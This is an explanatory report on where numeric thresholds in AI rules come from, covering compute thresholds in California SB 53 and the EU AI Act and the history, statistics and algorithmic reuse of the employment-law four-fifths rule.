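# Where the numeric thresholds in AI rules come from and whether they transfer

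## What a numeric threshold does in a rule

A numeric threshold is a number at which a rule changes what it requires, permits or presumes. Examples include the blood-alcohol level at which driving becomes an offence and the income at which a higher tax rate begins. AI rules now contain many such numbers. Some come from older fields, such as employment law. Lawmakers chose others specifically for AI, such as the amount of computation at which a model counts as one of the most advanced.

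American federal guidelines on hiring contain a well-known threshold that applies to any selection procedure, including software that sorts job applications. If a procedure selects one group at less than four-fifths (0.8) of the rate of the group with the highest selection rate, federal agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group under a neutral practice (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Suppose the software passes 50 per cent of the men who apply and 35 per cent of the women. The ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7, which is below the threshold.

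*California SB 53* (2025), a frontier AI law reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation, covers a general-purpose model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train it. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. The law counts a risk as "catastrophic" if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than $1 billion of property damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

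Each of these thresholds has three parts: a quantity that somebody measures, a cutoff on that quantity, and a consequence of crossing it. People quote the cutoff, but a rule's effect also depends on the other two parts. A developer can estimate its training compute before the run begins, whereas an employer learns its selection ratio only after processing the applicants. The $1 billion figure in the California law describes damage from an incident that has not happened, so a company can only forecast it. The duties attached to that figure are to assess, disclose and report, and the law does not bar a company from releasing a model whose risks exceed it.

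### Screens, limits and presumptions

Thresholds differ a great deal in what happens on the far side. A screen only decides which cases get a closer look. The four-fifths rule works this way, and its text has exceptions in both directions. Agencies may find adverse impact in a smaller gap if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. They may let a larger gap pass if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of applicants unusual. An employer on the wrong side of the ratio can still defend the procedure with evidence that it picks people who can do the job. (The guidelines were still in force in July 2026, though the EEOC plans to rescind them, according to the law firm bulletin Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026).)

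A limit is a threshold that nobody may cross. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the usual example, from aviation, in its briefing *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, using accident data and failure modes that engineers understand well.

In practice, the numeric threshold in the European Union's AI Act mostly determines who has to argue about a model's classification. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That puts the model in the class with systemic risk, which carries extra duties, unless the provider shows that it is an exception. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the European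 Commission's *Article 52* lets it submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" for an exception at the same time. If the Commission finds them too weak, the classification stands. For a model below the threshold, the burden is on the Commission, which can still designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel but must base the decision on listed criteria.

### Proxies and the two kinds of error

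Lawmakers want to prevent property damage for its own sake. Training compute is not harmful in itself, but rules use it as a proxy, or stand-in, for the finished model's abilities, which are in turn a proxy for the harm that might result.

The case for using compute as a proxy is that developers who used more of it have so far tended to get more capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three further conditions: someone must be able to measure or report the compute reliably, the threshold must separate high-risk systems from lower-risk ones, and it must keep doing so as the field advances. Even the first condition is uncertain, because regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state legislature drew on, says that thresholds "necessarily center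 what can be measured", including in cases where nobody can fully measure the risk itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of a proxy going wrong. Pre-training is the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. California's definition partly fixes this problem by also counting the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

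Any threshold on an imperfect proxy produces both false positives, which are harmless cases it flags, and false negatives, which are harmful cases it misses. California's legislators knowingly accepted the risk of false negatives. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also notes that better algorithms could let developers train riskier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

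Whether a threshold is accurate enough depends on what happens when a model crosses it, so a number that is tolerable as a screen can be indefensible as a limit. Suppose 100 models lie above a compute line and 400 below it, and that 10 of those above and 2 of those below are dangerous. The line then produces 90 false positives and 2 false negatives. If crossing it triggers a review that costs $1 million, the false positives cost $90 million in total, which an industry of this size can bear. If crossing the same line triggers a ban, and each harmless model would have been worth $500 million to its users, the same 90 errors cost $45 billion. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the related point that the burden of an audit depends partly on the standards the auditors apply.

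*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could halt AI development, proposes using a training compute threshold to define what a pause would ban. It concedes that compute is an indirect proxy and that better algorithms will keep lowering the amount a dangerous model needs. But it argues that compute is objective, that regulators can act on it before uncontrollable abilities emerge, and that testing models directly cannot account for every risk.

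The argument depends on the last of these claims. In the example above, a screen also stops the ten dangerous models if the reviewers recognise them, so a ban does better only where review fails. If reviewers would pass even one model that goes on to do a trillion dollars of damage, $45 billion is cheap. A limit on a crude proxy can therefore make sense, but its defenders need a view of how bad the missed cases are and how often review misses them, which is much more than someone proposing a screen needs.

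Lowering the cutoff would catch the two missed models but also cover more harmless ones, and raising it would do the reverse. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that people disagree about which error is more acceptable, so measurement alone cannot produce a cutoff that suits everyone. To reduce both errors at once, a lawmaker needs a better measure. The Frontier Model Forum compares four kinds of AI threshold, largely by how close each comes to providing one.

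| Kind of threshold | What somebody measures | Link to harm | Difficulty of measuring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Operations used in training | Indirect, by way of capability | Relatively easy |
| Capability | What a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen | Closer, but can miss how people use the system after release | Easier than estimating risk |
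| Outcome | Whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that ends in a named intolerable harm | Starts from the harm itself | Depends on testing against chosen scenarios |
| Risk | The estimated probability and severity of harm | The most direct | Hard: little historical data, unfamiliar failure modes |

Measures closer to the harm are generally harder to take. The Forum concludes that compute is at best an initial filter, and that capability thresholds, the most common kind in company safety policies when it wrote in February 2025, are an effective compromise. Its members write those policies, so the preference is unsurprising, but that has no bearing on whether the reasoning is sound. Capability and outcome thresholds are usually descriptions rather than numbers, and deciding whether a model has reached one takes judgement that counting operations does not.

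Researchers disagree about which trade-off is best. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, identifies three views in the literature: some researchers favour compute thresholds if regulators run them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and some would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to the risk. It suggests that a test combining compute and evaluation results might improve one side of a trade-off without worsening the other.

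### Why lawmakers choose a number

The alternative to a number is usually a standard such as "reasonable care". In *Rules Versus Standards*, the classic economic treatment, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court decides whether what somebody did was good enough.

The choice between a rule and a standard then depends on who has to work out the right answer, and how often. With a rule, the lawmaker does this once, in advance, while with a standard, everyone subject to it has to predict what a court would decide, and each court has to work out the answer again. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and similar from case to case, and standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. People are also more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out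 how it applies.

Hiring fits the description of frequent, similar conduct, but frontier AI does not obviously fit it, because few companies train such models and each model differs from the last. On frequency alone, Kaplow's argument seems to favour a standard. The need to know early, however, favours a number. A company wants to find out whether a law covers its model before it pays for the training run, and it is too late for a court to first define reasonable care after a catastrophe.

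California's law makes these advantages criteria for reviewing its definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The list does not include how well the number predicts danger, although the definitions are supposed to keep up with technology and the scientific literature. After using numbers to determine who is covered, the law works much more like a standard, because large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how they apply them.

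A numeric threshold provides certainty but misclassifies some cases. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed the law is. A single number is a very simple rule, and much of its crudeness comes from that simplicity. Lawmakers can add terms, as California did when it applied its heavier duties only to developers that also exceed the revenue threshold, but each added term makes the rule harder to apply.

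A numeric threshold also encourages developers to stay just under it. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can trim it by about 5 per cent and escape the California definition, probably with little loss of ability in the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* names subtler routes, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and spreading a run across reporting boundaries. The California and EU texts both count computation cumulatively, which blocks the simplest way of evading the threshold by splitting a run into stages. A standard has no number to stay under, but nobody subject to it can be sure how it applies to them.

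### Judging a number in a new setting

Arguments about a threshold often mix up three questions: why there is a line, why it uses this quantity, and why it sits at this value. Certainty and cheap enforcement justify only having a line. Evidence that compute correlates with capability supports the choice of quantity. The recital to the EU Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also concerns the choice of quantity, since it calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality and capabilities.

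These reasons don't explain why the EU threshold is 10^25 in particular. California had much the same reasons for setting a threshold and for basing it on compute, but its threshold is ten times higher. Both values could be right, since they trigger different duties, but the shared reasons can't have determined either one. The EU value is provisional because the Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, whereas California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Whether a partly arbitrary value can still be justified depends on how it is set.

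The distinction matters once a number moves. A regulator who borrows 0.8 from hiring law may have good reasons for wanting some line and still have none for that value in the new setting. The following four questions are this report's own test of such a transfer, and the later sections apply them to each kind of threshold:

1. Does the number measure the same thing? A ratio of people hired and a ratio of scores that a model assigns may share a formula and little else.
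2. Does that thing relate to harm in the same way? A ratio or an operation count can mean one level of danger where somebody first chose it and another where somebody reuses it.
3. Are the costs of error similar? A cutoff that suits cheap false positives may be far too strict, or too lax, where the stakes differ.
4. Does crossing the line have the same consequence? A screen that becomes a limit has changed even if every digit stays the same.

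A failure on any one of these removes the number's original justification, though a new one may be possible. The reasoning behind a number can also transfer when the number itself doesn't. An aviation regulator's practice of stating how much risk is acceptable might carry over to AI even if a probability per flight hour means nothing there.

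## The four-fifths rule in employment law

The four-fifths rule fills a gap that the Supreme Court left in 1971. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Court dealt with a company that required workers to have a high school education or to pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements kept out Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had a significant connection to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The justices ruled against the company anyway, because they read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination, as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. (These details come from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is otherwise hostile to the ruling.)

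After *Griggs*, an employer whose test rejected one group at a substantially higher rate had to show that the test was related to the job. The Court did not explain how much higher was substantial, and the appeals courts disagreed. In 1972 the Second Circuit found a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 large enough. In 1975 the Tenth Circuit considered rates of 4.27 and 2.01 per cent, a ratio of more than 2 to 1, and found the difference too small.

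### Where the 80 per cent came from

California's Fair Employment Practices Commission, the state agency that handled job discrimination, appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing in 1971 and published the committee's guidelines in October 1972. Most California employers already had to follow two similar sets of federal standards, so the committee kept those and added explanations of the unclear parts. One addition defined "adverse effect", which federal rules now call adverse impact.

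The definition of adverse effect had two conditions, and both had to be met. First, the difference in rejection rates between a protected group and everybody else had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Second, the protected group's acceptance rate had to be below 80 per cent of the rate for everybody else.

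California's definition, then, required more than a low ratio. The 80 per cent threshold mattered mainly to large employers, because with enough applicants even a modest gap is statistically significant. Suppose an employer hired 300 of 1,000 men and 260 of 1,000 women. Chance would rarely produce that gap, but the ratio is 0.87, so the gap fell outside California's definition.

The California text gives no reason for choosing 80 percent rather than 75 or 90, and no derivation seems to have survived. The surviving reasons are for having some threshold, so that employers would know which tests to spend money validating. An employer that needed to defend a test had to validate it by gathering evidence that the test predicts or reflects job performance. One such study, of about 200 bus drivers, cost around $400,000 in early-1970s dollars. By one estimate from 1975, only 200 to 300 industrial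 psychologists in the country were qualified and available to do the work.

Leaders of the industrial psychologists' division of the American Psychological Association made this argument to the Supreme Court in *Washington v. Davis*, which concerned a written test for police recruits in the District of Columbia. They urged the justices to adopt the California definition because it was suitably strict and easy to work with. A 75 per cent threshold could have met the same description, and it would also have limited the demands on psychologists' time. The Court decided the case in 1976 without addressing the percentage.

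By then the number was entering federal policy. The Labor Department's office for government contractors had endorsed the California definition in July 1974. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice had followed different guidelines on tests until August 1978, when they jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

The federal version kept the 0.8 threshold but changed the definition in two ways. It compared each group with the group that had the highest selection rate, whereas California had compared it with everybody else. It also dropped statistical significance from the main test, so a ratio below 0.8, which had been only one of two conditions in California, was now generally enough by itself to count as evidence of adverse impact.

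In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of official questions and answers, the agencies defended the second change by explaining that when an employer selects few people, a significance test will probably fail to confirm even a large real difference. They wanted something practical and easy to administer. This is a decent reason to use a ratio, but it doesn't help determine whether the cutoff should be 0.8.

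### What the rule did

Under the guidelines, only a procedure with an adverse impact needs validation or some other lawful justification. So agencies used the ratio to decide where to focus enforcement, and employers used it to identify which procedures they needed to defend.

EEOC (1978) accepts three kinds of validation evidence. An employer can show that test scores correlate with job performance, that the test's content is a representative sample of the job, or that the test measures traits important to the job. The employer must also look for alternatives that would serve about as well with less adverse impact.

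In their questions and answers, the agencies describe the four-fifths figure as a "rule of thumb", not a legal definition of discrimination. It was meant to keep enforcement agencies focused on serious discrepancies. In their example, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the white rate, which is the highest, gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact, because the ratio must be below 0.80.

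Agencies first applied the ratio to the whole hiring process, a policy known as the "bottom line". If the overall result passed, they usually did not examine the separate steps, so an employer could keep a test with a ratio well under 0.8 if the other steps made up the difference. The policy had exceptions, for instance when courts had already found that a requirement, such as a minimum height, was unrelated to similar jobs.

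The exceptions in section 4(D) let agencies depart from the four-fifths ratio in both directions. In one of their examples, a ban on hiring people with arrest records would disqualify 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates would be 90 and 96 per cent, a ratio of 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic people would be two and a half times as likely to be turned away, and the agencies would find adverse impact.

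If every group passes at a rate of 80 per cent or more, the ratio between any two groups' pass rates cannot fall below 0.8, however unequal their rejection rates are. Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, grant that the rule is intuitive and its arithmetic is simple, but they find many ambiguities in how the guidelines define it and how people use it.

The agencies also considered an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20 and 15 per cent, so the ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher, at 20 per cent against 18.75. The agencies thought it generally wrong to demand validation or take action when one changed hire would reverse the result, unless the gap had lasted long enough to form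 a pattern.

If an employer kept no records and employed fewer members of a group than the local labour market would suggest, the EEOC allowed agencies to infer adverse impact from the missing data.

### Two employers with the same ratio

Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that each hire 30 per cent of the men who apply and 20 per cent of the women. At both firms, the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The larger firm hires 30 men and 20 women from 100 applicants of each sex, and the smaller hires 3 men and 2 women from 10 of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would also have been 0.67, but with men hired at the lower rate.

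At the larger firm, three hires would have to change before the ratio rose above 0.8, and six before women came out ahead. That is better evidence, though still not very good. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides the difference in rates by its standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. If both sexes really have the firm's overall hiring rate of 25 per cent, the calculation is:

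z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 / 0.061 ≈ 1.6

The larger firm's gap is not significant at the conventional 5 per cent level, which requires a z of 1.96, and neither is the smaller firm's, with a z of about 0.5. Both firms would therefore have passed under California's 1972 definition. Under the federal guidelines, the smaller firm is safe because of the one-hire test, but the larger one probably has to defend its procedure unless an agency thinks 50 hires are few enough for the small-numbers exception. The guidelines don't give a cutoff for that exception.

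*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published in *Management Science* in 1979, examined how often the rule gives the wrong answer over a range of true passing rates. It found that in many situations the rule flags a substantial fraction of employers that give every group the same chance and misses a large number of real cases of discrimination.

The table shows the scale of these errors for firms like the two above, assuming that each applicant has an independent chance of being hired. In the middle column, men and women both have a 25 per cent chance, so any flag is a false positive. In the last column, the true chances are 30 per cent for men and 20 per cent for women, so a ratio of 0.8 or above is a false negative.

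| Applicants of each sex | Equal chances, but one sex's ratio falls below 0.8 | Unequal chances, but the women's ratio does not fall below 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 78% | 41% |
| 100 | 36% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the four-fifths rule works well on these firms. With 100 of each, it wrongly flags about a third of the firms that treat men and women alike. A significance test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly flag only about one in twenty of those, but it would miss more than 60 per cent of the firms with unequal chances. So the agencies were right that significance tests miss many such firms at this sample size. By choosing the four-fifths rule, they accepted about seven times as many false positives in exchange for far fewer misses.

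Comparing each group with the most successful one makes false positives even more common, because the more groups there are, the further apart the highest and lowest rates will be by chance. For up to ten groups with the same true passing rate, the 1979 analysis gives the number of applicants each group needs before the expected lowest rate reaches four-fifths of the expected highest. With five groups of 100 applicants each, all with a true rate of 25 per cent, the highest observed rate will average about 30 per cent and the lowest about 20. The ratio of those averages is about 0.67, the same as for the two firms.

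These figures come from applying the ratio mechanically, which the guidelines told agencies not to do, and the exceptions would remove many of the false positives among small employers. How much the remaining errors mattered depended on the next step. In principle this was only a request for more information, but the information requested was a validation study. Raghavan and Kim note that these studies were complex and costly enough to give employers a strong incentive to avoid scrutiny. An employer could do that by choosing a fairer test or by adjusting whom it hired until the ratio reached four-fifths.

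### How courts treated the ratio

A disparate-impact case has three stages, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths ratio is relevant only to the first stage, and even there judges never accepted it as the test.

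In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that critics had attacked the rule on technical grounds and that it gave courts only a rule of thumb. The First Circuit, in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), called it a "helpful benchmark in certain circumstances" but warned courts not to treat it as generally decisive. In 2010, the Third Circuit did not find the rule particularly persuasive, at least as a test plaintiffs must meet to establish an initial case.

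In the decisions that Raghavan and Kim collect, some courts have accepted a ratio under 0.8 as enough for the first stage, while others have refused to when the samples were small. Raghavan and Kim also conclude that a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8, citing *Jones* among other cases.

Judges more often ask whether a gap is statistically significant, at a level such as 10, 5 or 1 per cent. Some also ask whether it is large enough to matter in practice, and may use the four-fifths ratio among other measures to decide. Considering both significance and size is close to what California required in 1972. The larger firm in the example could fail the EEOC's test and still win in court at the first stage, because its gap is not quite significant even at the 10 per cent level.

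The difference makes sense because an agency choosing which of many employers to examine can tolerate more false positives than a court deciding whether one employer must mount a defence. According to the guidelines, the ratio was not meant for resolving individual complaints.

### The move to rescind the guidelines

In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims lower priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional.

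The office argues that because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some protected group, liability for effects alone gives employers reason to watch the racial balance of their results and correct it by making decisions based on race. It adds that the government may not pressure others into discrimination that it could not lawfully practise itself. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates outperformed the others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that the city lacked a strong basis for that fear and had itself broken Title VII.

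The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. It would presume that workplace requirements are job related and leave employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap between groups, and produce evidence of an alternative that works equally well. According to the Justice Department's summary, employers could then use aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores without being liable merely because the results differ.

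The office objects to the consequences of falling below the cutoff, whether the cutoff is 0.8 or some other figure. Its presumption would remove most of those consequences. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 would no longer need a validation study, only a rational business purpose.

Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which refers to effects. They accuse the office of relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and of offering no evidence that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race. They also warn that the opinion would let employers use untested screening software, and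 that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal checks on such software.

The former officials have the better argument on the burden of proof. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court left plaintiffs with the burden of persuasion on business justification, and Congress overrode that part of the decision in 1991. A presumption that every requirement is job related comes close to restoring that burden.

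The incentive argument is harder to dismiss, even without evidence of how often employers respond in this way. Validation was expensive, the bottom-line policy rewarded employers for the overall balance of their hiring, and a published ratio gave them an exact target. But rescinding the guidelines leaves that pressure in place, because the liability comes from the statute. It also removes the official method for justifying keeping a test with an adverse impact, and an employer without that method may find it safer to adjust its hiring numbers.

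The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which regulates federal hiring, acted first. Its interim rule removing references to the guidelines took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. OPM kept the requirement that federal selection methods be job related and based on sound job analysis, and it invited comments for 60 days.

The EEOC's version of the four-fifths rule is the one that matters for private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned a final rescission for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and did not open the plan to public comment. In October it sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rescission had appeared by early December, so the rule was still formally in force. A separate proposal would end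 the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity. That could matter more than losing the four-fifths rule, because selection ratios and significance tests both require those records.

If both changes go through, Title VII will still contain the three stages of a disparate-impact case. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind federal courts. Those courts never depended on the four-fifths ratio, so losing it should change little in litigation. Losing the guidelines' validation standards could matter more, because courts had long treated them as the accepted way to prove business necessity. National Law Review considers it an open question whether judges will keep doing so, and warns that employers who discard their validation records now may later need them for their defence.

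## The four-fifths rule as a test of algorithms

By the time the EEOC moved to rescind the four-fifths rule, computer scientists had been using the number for about a decade, often for decisions that have nothing to do with jobs. The foundational version is in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), by Michael Feldman and colleagues, who defined disparate impact as a property of a dataset. Take a favourable yes-or-no outcome, such as "hire", and split people into a majority and a minority. The dataset has disparate impact if

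Pr(yes | minority) / Pr(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

where each Pr is the share of that group that gets the favourable outcome.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces how the federal guideline became this formula. Under the guideline, agencies generally treat a low ratio as evidence of adverse impact, whereas the formula defines disparate impact as a low ratio. The formula also covers any favourable decision and any two-way split of people, while the guideline covers employment decisions and groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity.

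The formula also compares the minority with the majority, while the guideline compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, so the two can give opposite results. If an employer hires 30 per cent of the majority and 50 per cent of the minority, the ratio is 1.67 under the formula, which passes, but 0.6 under the guideline, which falls below four-fifths. In the agencies' own example, a group with a ratio of exactly 0.80 passed, but under the formula that ratio counts as disparate impact.

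Watkins and Chen call this "epistemic trespassing", which means experts in one field passing judgement in another where they lack competence. A developer who computes one ratio and labels it "disparate impact" has done only a small part of the legal analysis, because even at the first stage of a case a court also has to choose a comparison population and look for a causal link. Watkins and Chen concede that Feldman et al. said they used 0.8 for "notational convenience only", and that it is hard to show that the Feldman et al. paper caused what followed.

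### Toolkits and vendors

The four-fifths rule then appeared in software for measuring the fairness of models. Watkins and Chen surveyed seven such products, with figures from February 2022, and found that six suggested an 80 per cent threshold. The four open-source products had more than 600,000 downloads between them, though downloads are weak evidence of how many people relied on the threshold.

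In the notes to its audit-AI package, the hiring-test company pymetrics wrongly described a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". IBM applied the threshold in an AI Fairness 360 tutorial on medical spending. Two of the commercial products were aimed at or used in finance, although the federal fair-lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule.

Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, went further and applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates. (1.25 is 1/0.8, the same limit with the groups swapped.) Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of one group and 1.3 per cent of another. The ratio is 1.3, so the detector fails. A much worse detector that wrongly flags 40 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other has a ratio of 1.2 and passes.

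Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception, as its developers suggested no threshold and warned users about applying measures from one setting in another. Even so, Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, didn't find one, and took 80 per cent from IBM's toolkit.

Vendors of hiring software also cite the rule as a sign of legal compliance. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers typically build a model, compare selection rates across groups, remove the data attributes that contribute most to any gap, and rebuild the model until it passes. They may sincerely want to avoid discrimination, but a vendor that expects courts to use a certain test also has a strong commercial reason to pass it, whether or not the tool is fair.

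### The EEOC's guidance and New York's audits

In May 2023 the EEOC responded to such claims in a non-binding document, *Select Issues* (2023). It confirmed that a hiring algorithm is a selection procedure like any other, and that an employer may be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor wrongly assured the employer that it was safe. The agency warned that it might not accept compliance with the four-fifths rule as proof that a tool is lawful. It suggested that employers ask whether the vendor had relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard that courts often use, such as statistical significance.

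The EEOC also noted that developing an algorithm may produce several versions that work about equally well. An employer that considers a less discriminatory version during development may be liable for not adopting it. This gave developers a reason to keep looking for less discriminatory versions after the ratio reached 0.8.

The agency took the document off its website in January 2025 (National Law Review, *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance*, 2026). The removal did not change Title VII.

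New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The summary must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The impact ratio is the same as the federal selection ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces each group's selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the sample's median.

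New York City's Local Law 144 sets no cutoff. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, though even a ratio of 0.95 doesn't rule out a discrimination suit. The law relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to read the numbers and act on them, but there is little sign so far that they do. National Law Review cites a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which found that the city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. The auditors checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed.

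### The ratio as a target

The federal agencies designed the four-fifths rule to assess decisions an employer had already made about real applicants. A developer who tests a model before release has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model passes or fails only on a particular dataset, so it makes no sense to call the model itself compliant. A model that passes on applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, and there may be no useful model that passes in both.

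The developer also usually chooses the dataset. Take the larger firm from the previous section, and suppose a tool picks 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the developer adds six strong female candidates to the test data and the tool picks all six, the women's rate rises to 26 out of 106, or 24.5 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.82. The tool will still treat real applicants as it did before. A regulator can't easily prevent this by supplying a standard dataset, because a tool that analyses video interviews needs interviews and a tool that scores a questionnaire needs answers to that questionnaire.

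Rebuilding a model until it passes can mislead even an honest developer. With 100 applicants of each sex, a tool with true selection rates of 30 and 20 per cent passes about 24 per cent of the time, as the previous section showed. A developer who tries five versions with these same true rates, each on a fresh sample of that size, has about a 75 per cent chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.76⁵).

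A tool can also pass the four-fifths rule while working for only one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each would do the job well. The tool picks 30 men, of whom 27 would do well. It can't predict which women would do well, so it picks 30 more or less at random, of whom about 12 would. The ratio of selection rates is 1.0, yet the tool has rejected most of the capable women, and the employer will soon have records suggesting that women perform worse. Comparing selection rates can't detect this problem because it doesn't measure whether the tool selected the right people.

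Industrial psychologists were checking the ratio before putting a test into use long before machine learning, so early testing is not itself the problem. According to Raghavan and Kim, the difference is that psychologists then weighed the gap against the test's validity and the available alternatives. Much of the research on fair algorithms automates this step by having the computer find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8. This saves effort, but the developer may never learn why the gap arose or what other models were possible.

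### The same tool at different cutoffs

Hiring algorithms usually produce a score, and the employer sets the cutoff an applicant must reach to go through. The four-fifths ratio depends heavily on that cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. The table gives the results at four cutoffs, measured from the higher group's average.

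| Cutoff, in standard deviations | Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Ratio of pass rates | Lower group's rejection rate, as a multiple of the higher group's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 below | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| At the average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 1.4 |
| 1 above | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 | 1.02 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in every row. If the groups are the same size, the tool passes the four-fifths rule only when the employer lets through at least about 73 per cent of all applicants. With the cutoff one standard deviation above the average, the tool would pass only if the gap between the groups shrank from half a standard deviation to about a seventh of one.

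The stricter cutoffs aren't obviously more unfair. The last column shows the opposite pattern, because the lower group is nearly twice as likely as the other group to be rejected under the lenient cutoff, while the strictest cutoff rejects almost everybody. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white applicants and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, with one that hires 90 and 73 per cent, a ratio of 0.81. The first employer fails the rule and the second passes, but the second rejects 17 more of every 100 Black applicants than of every 100 white applicants.

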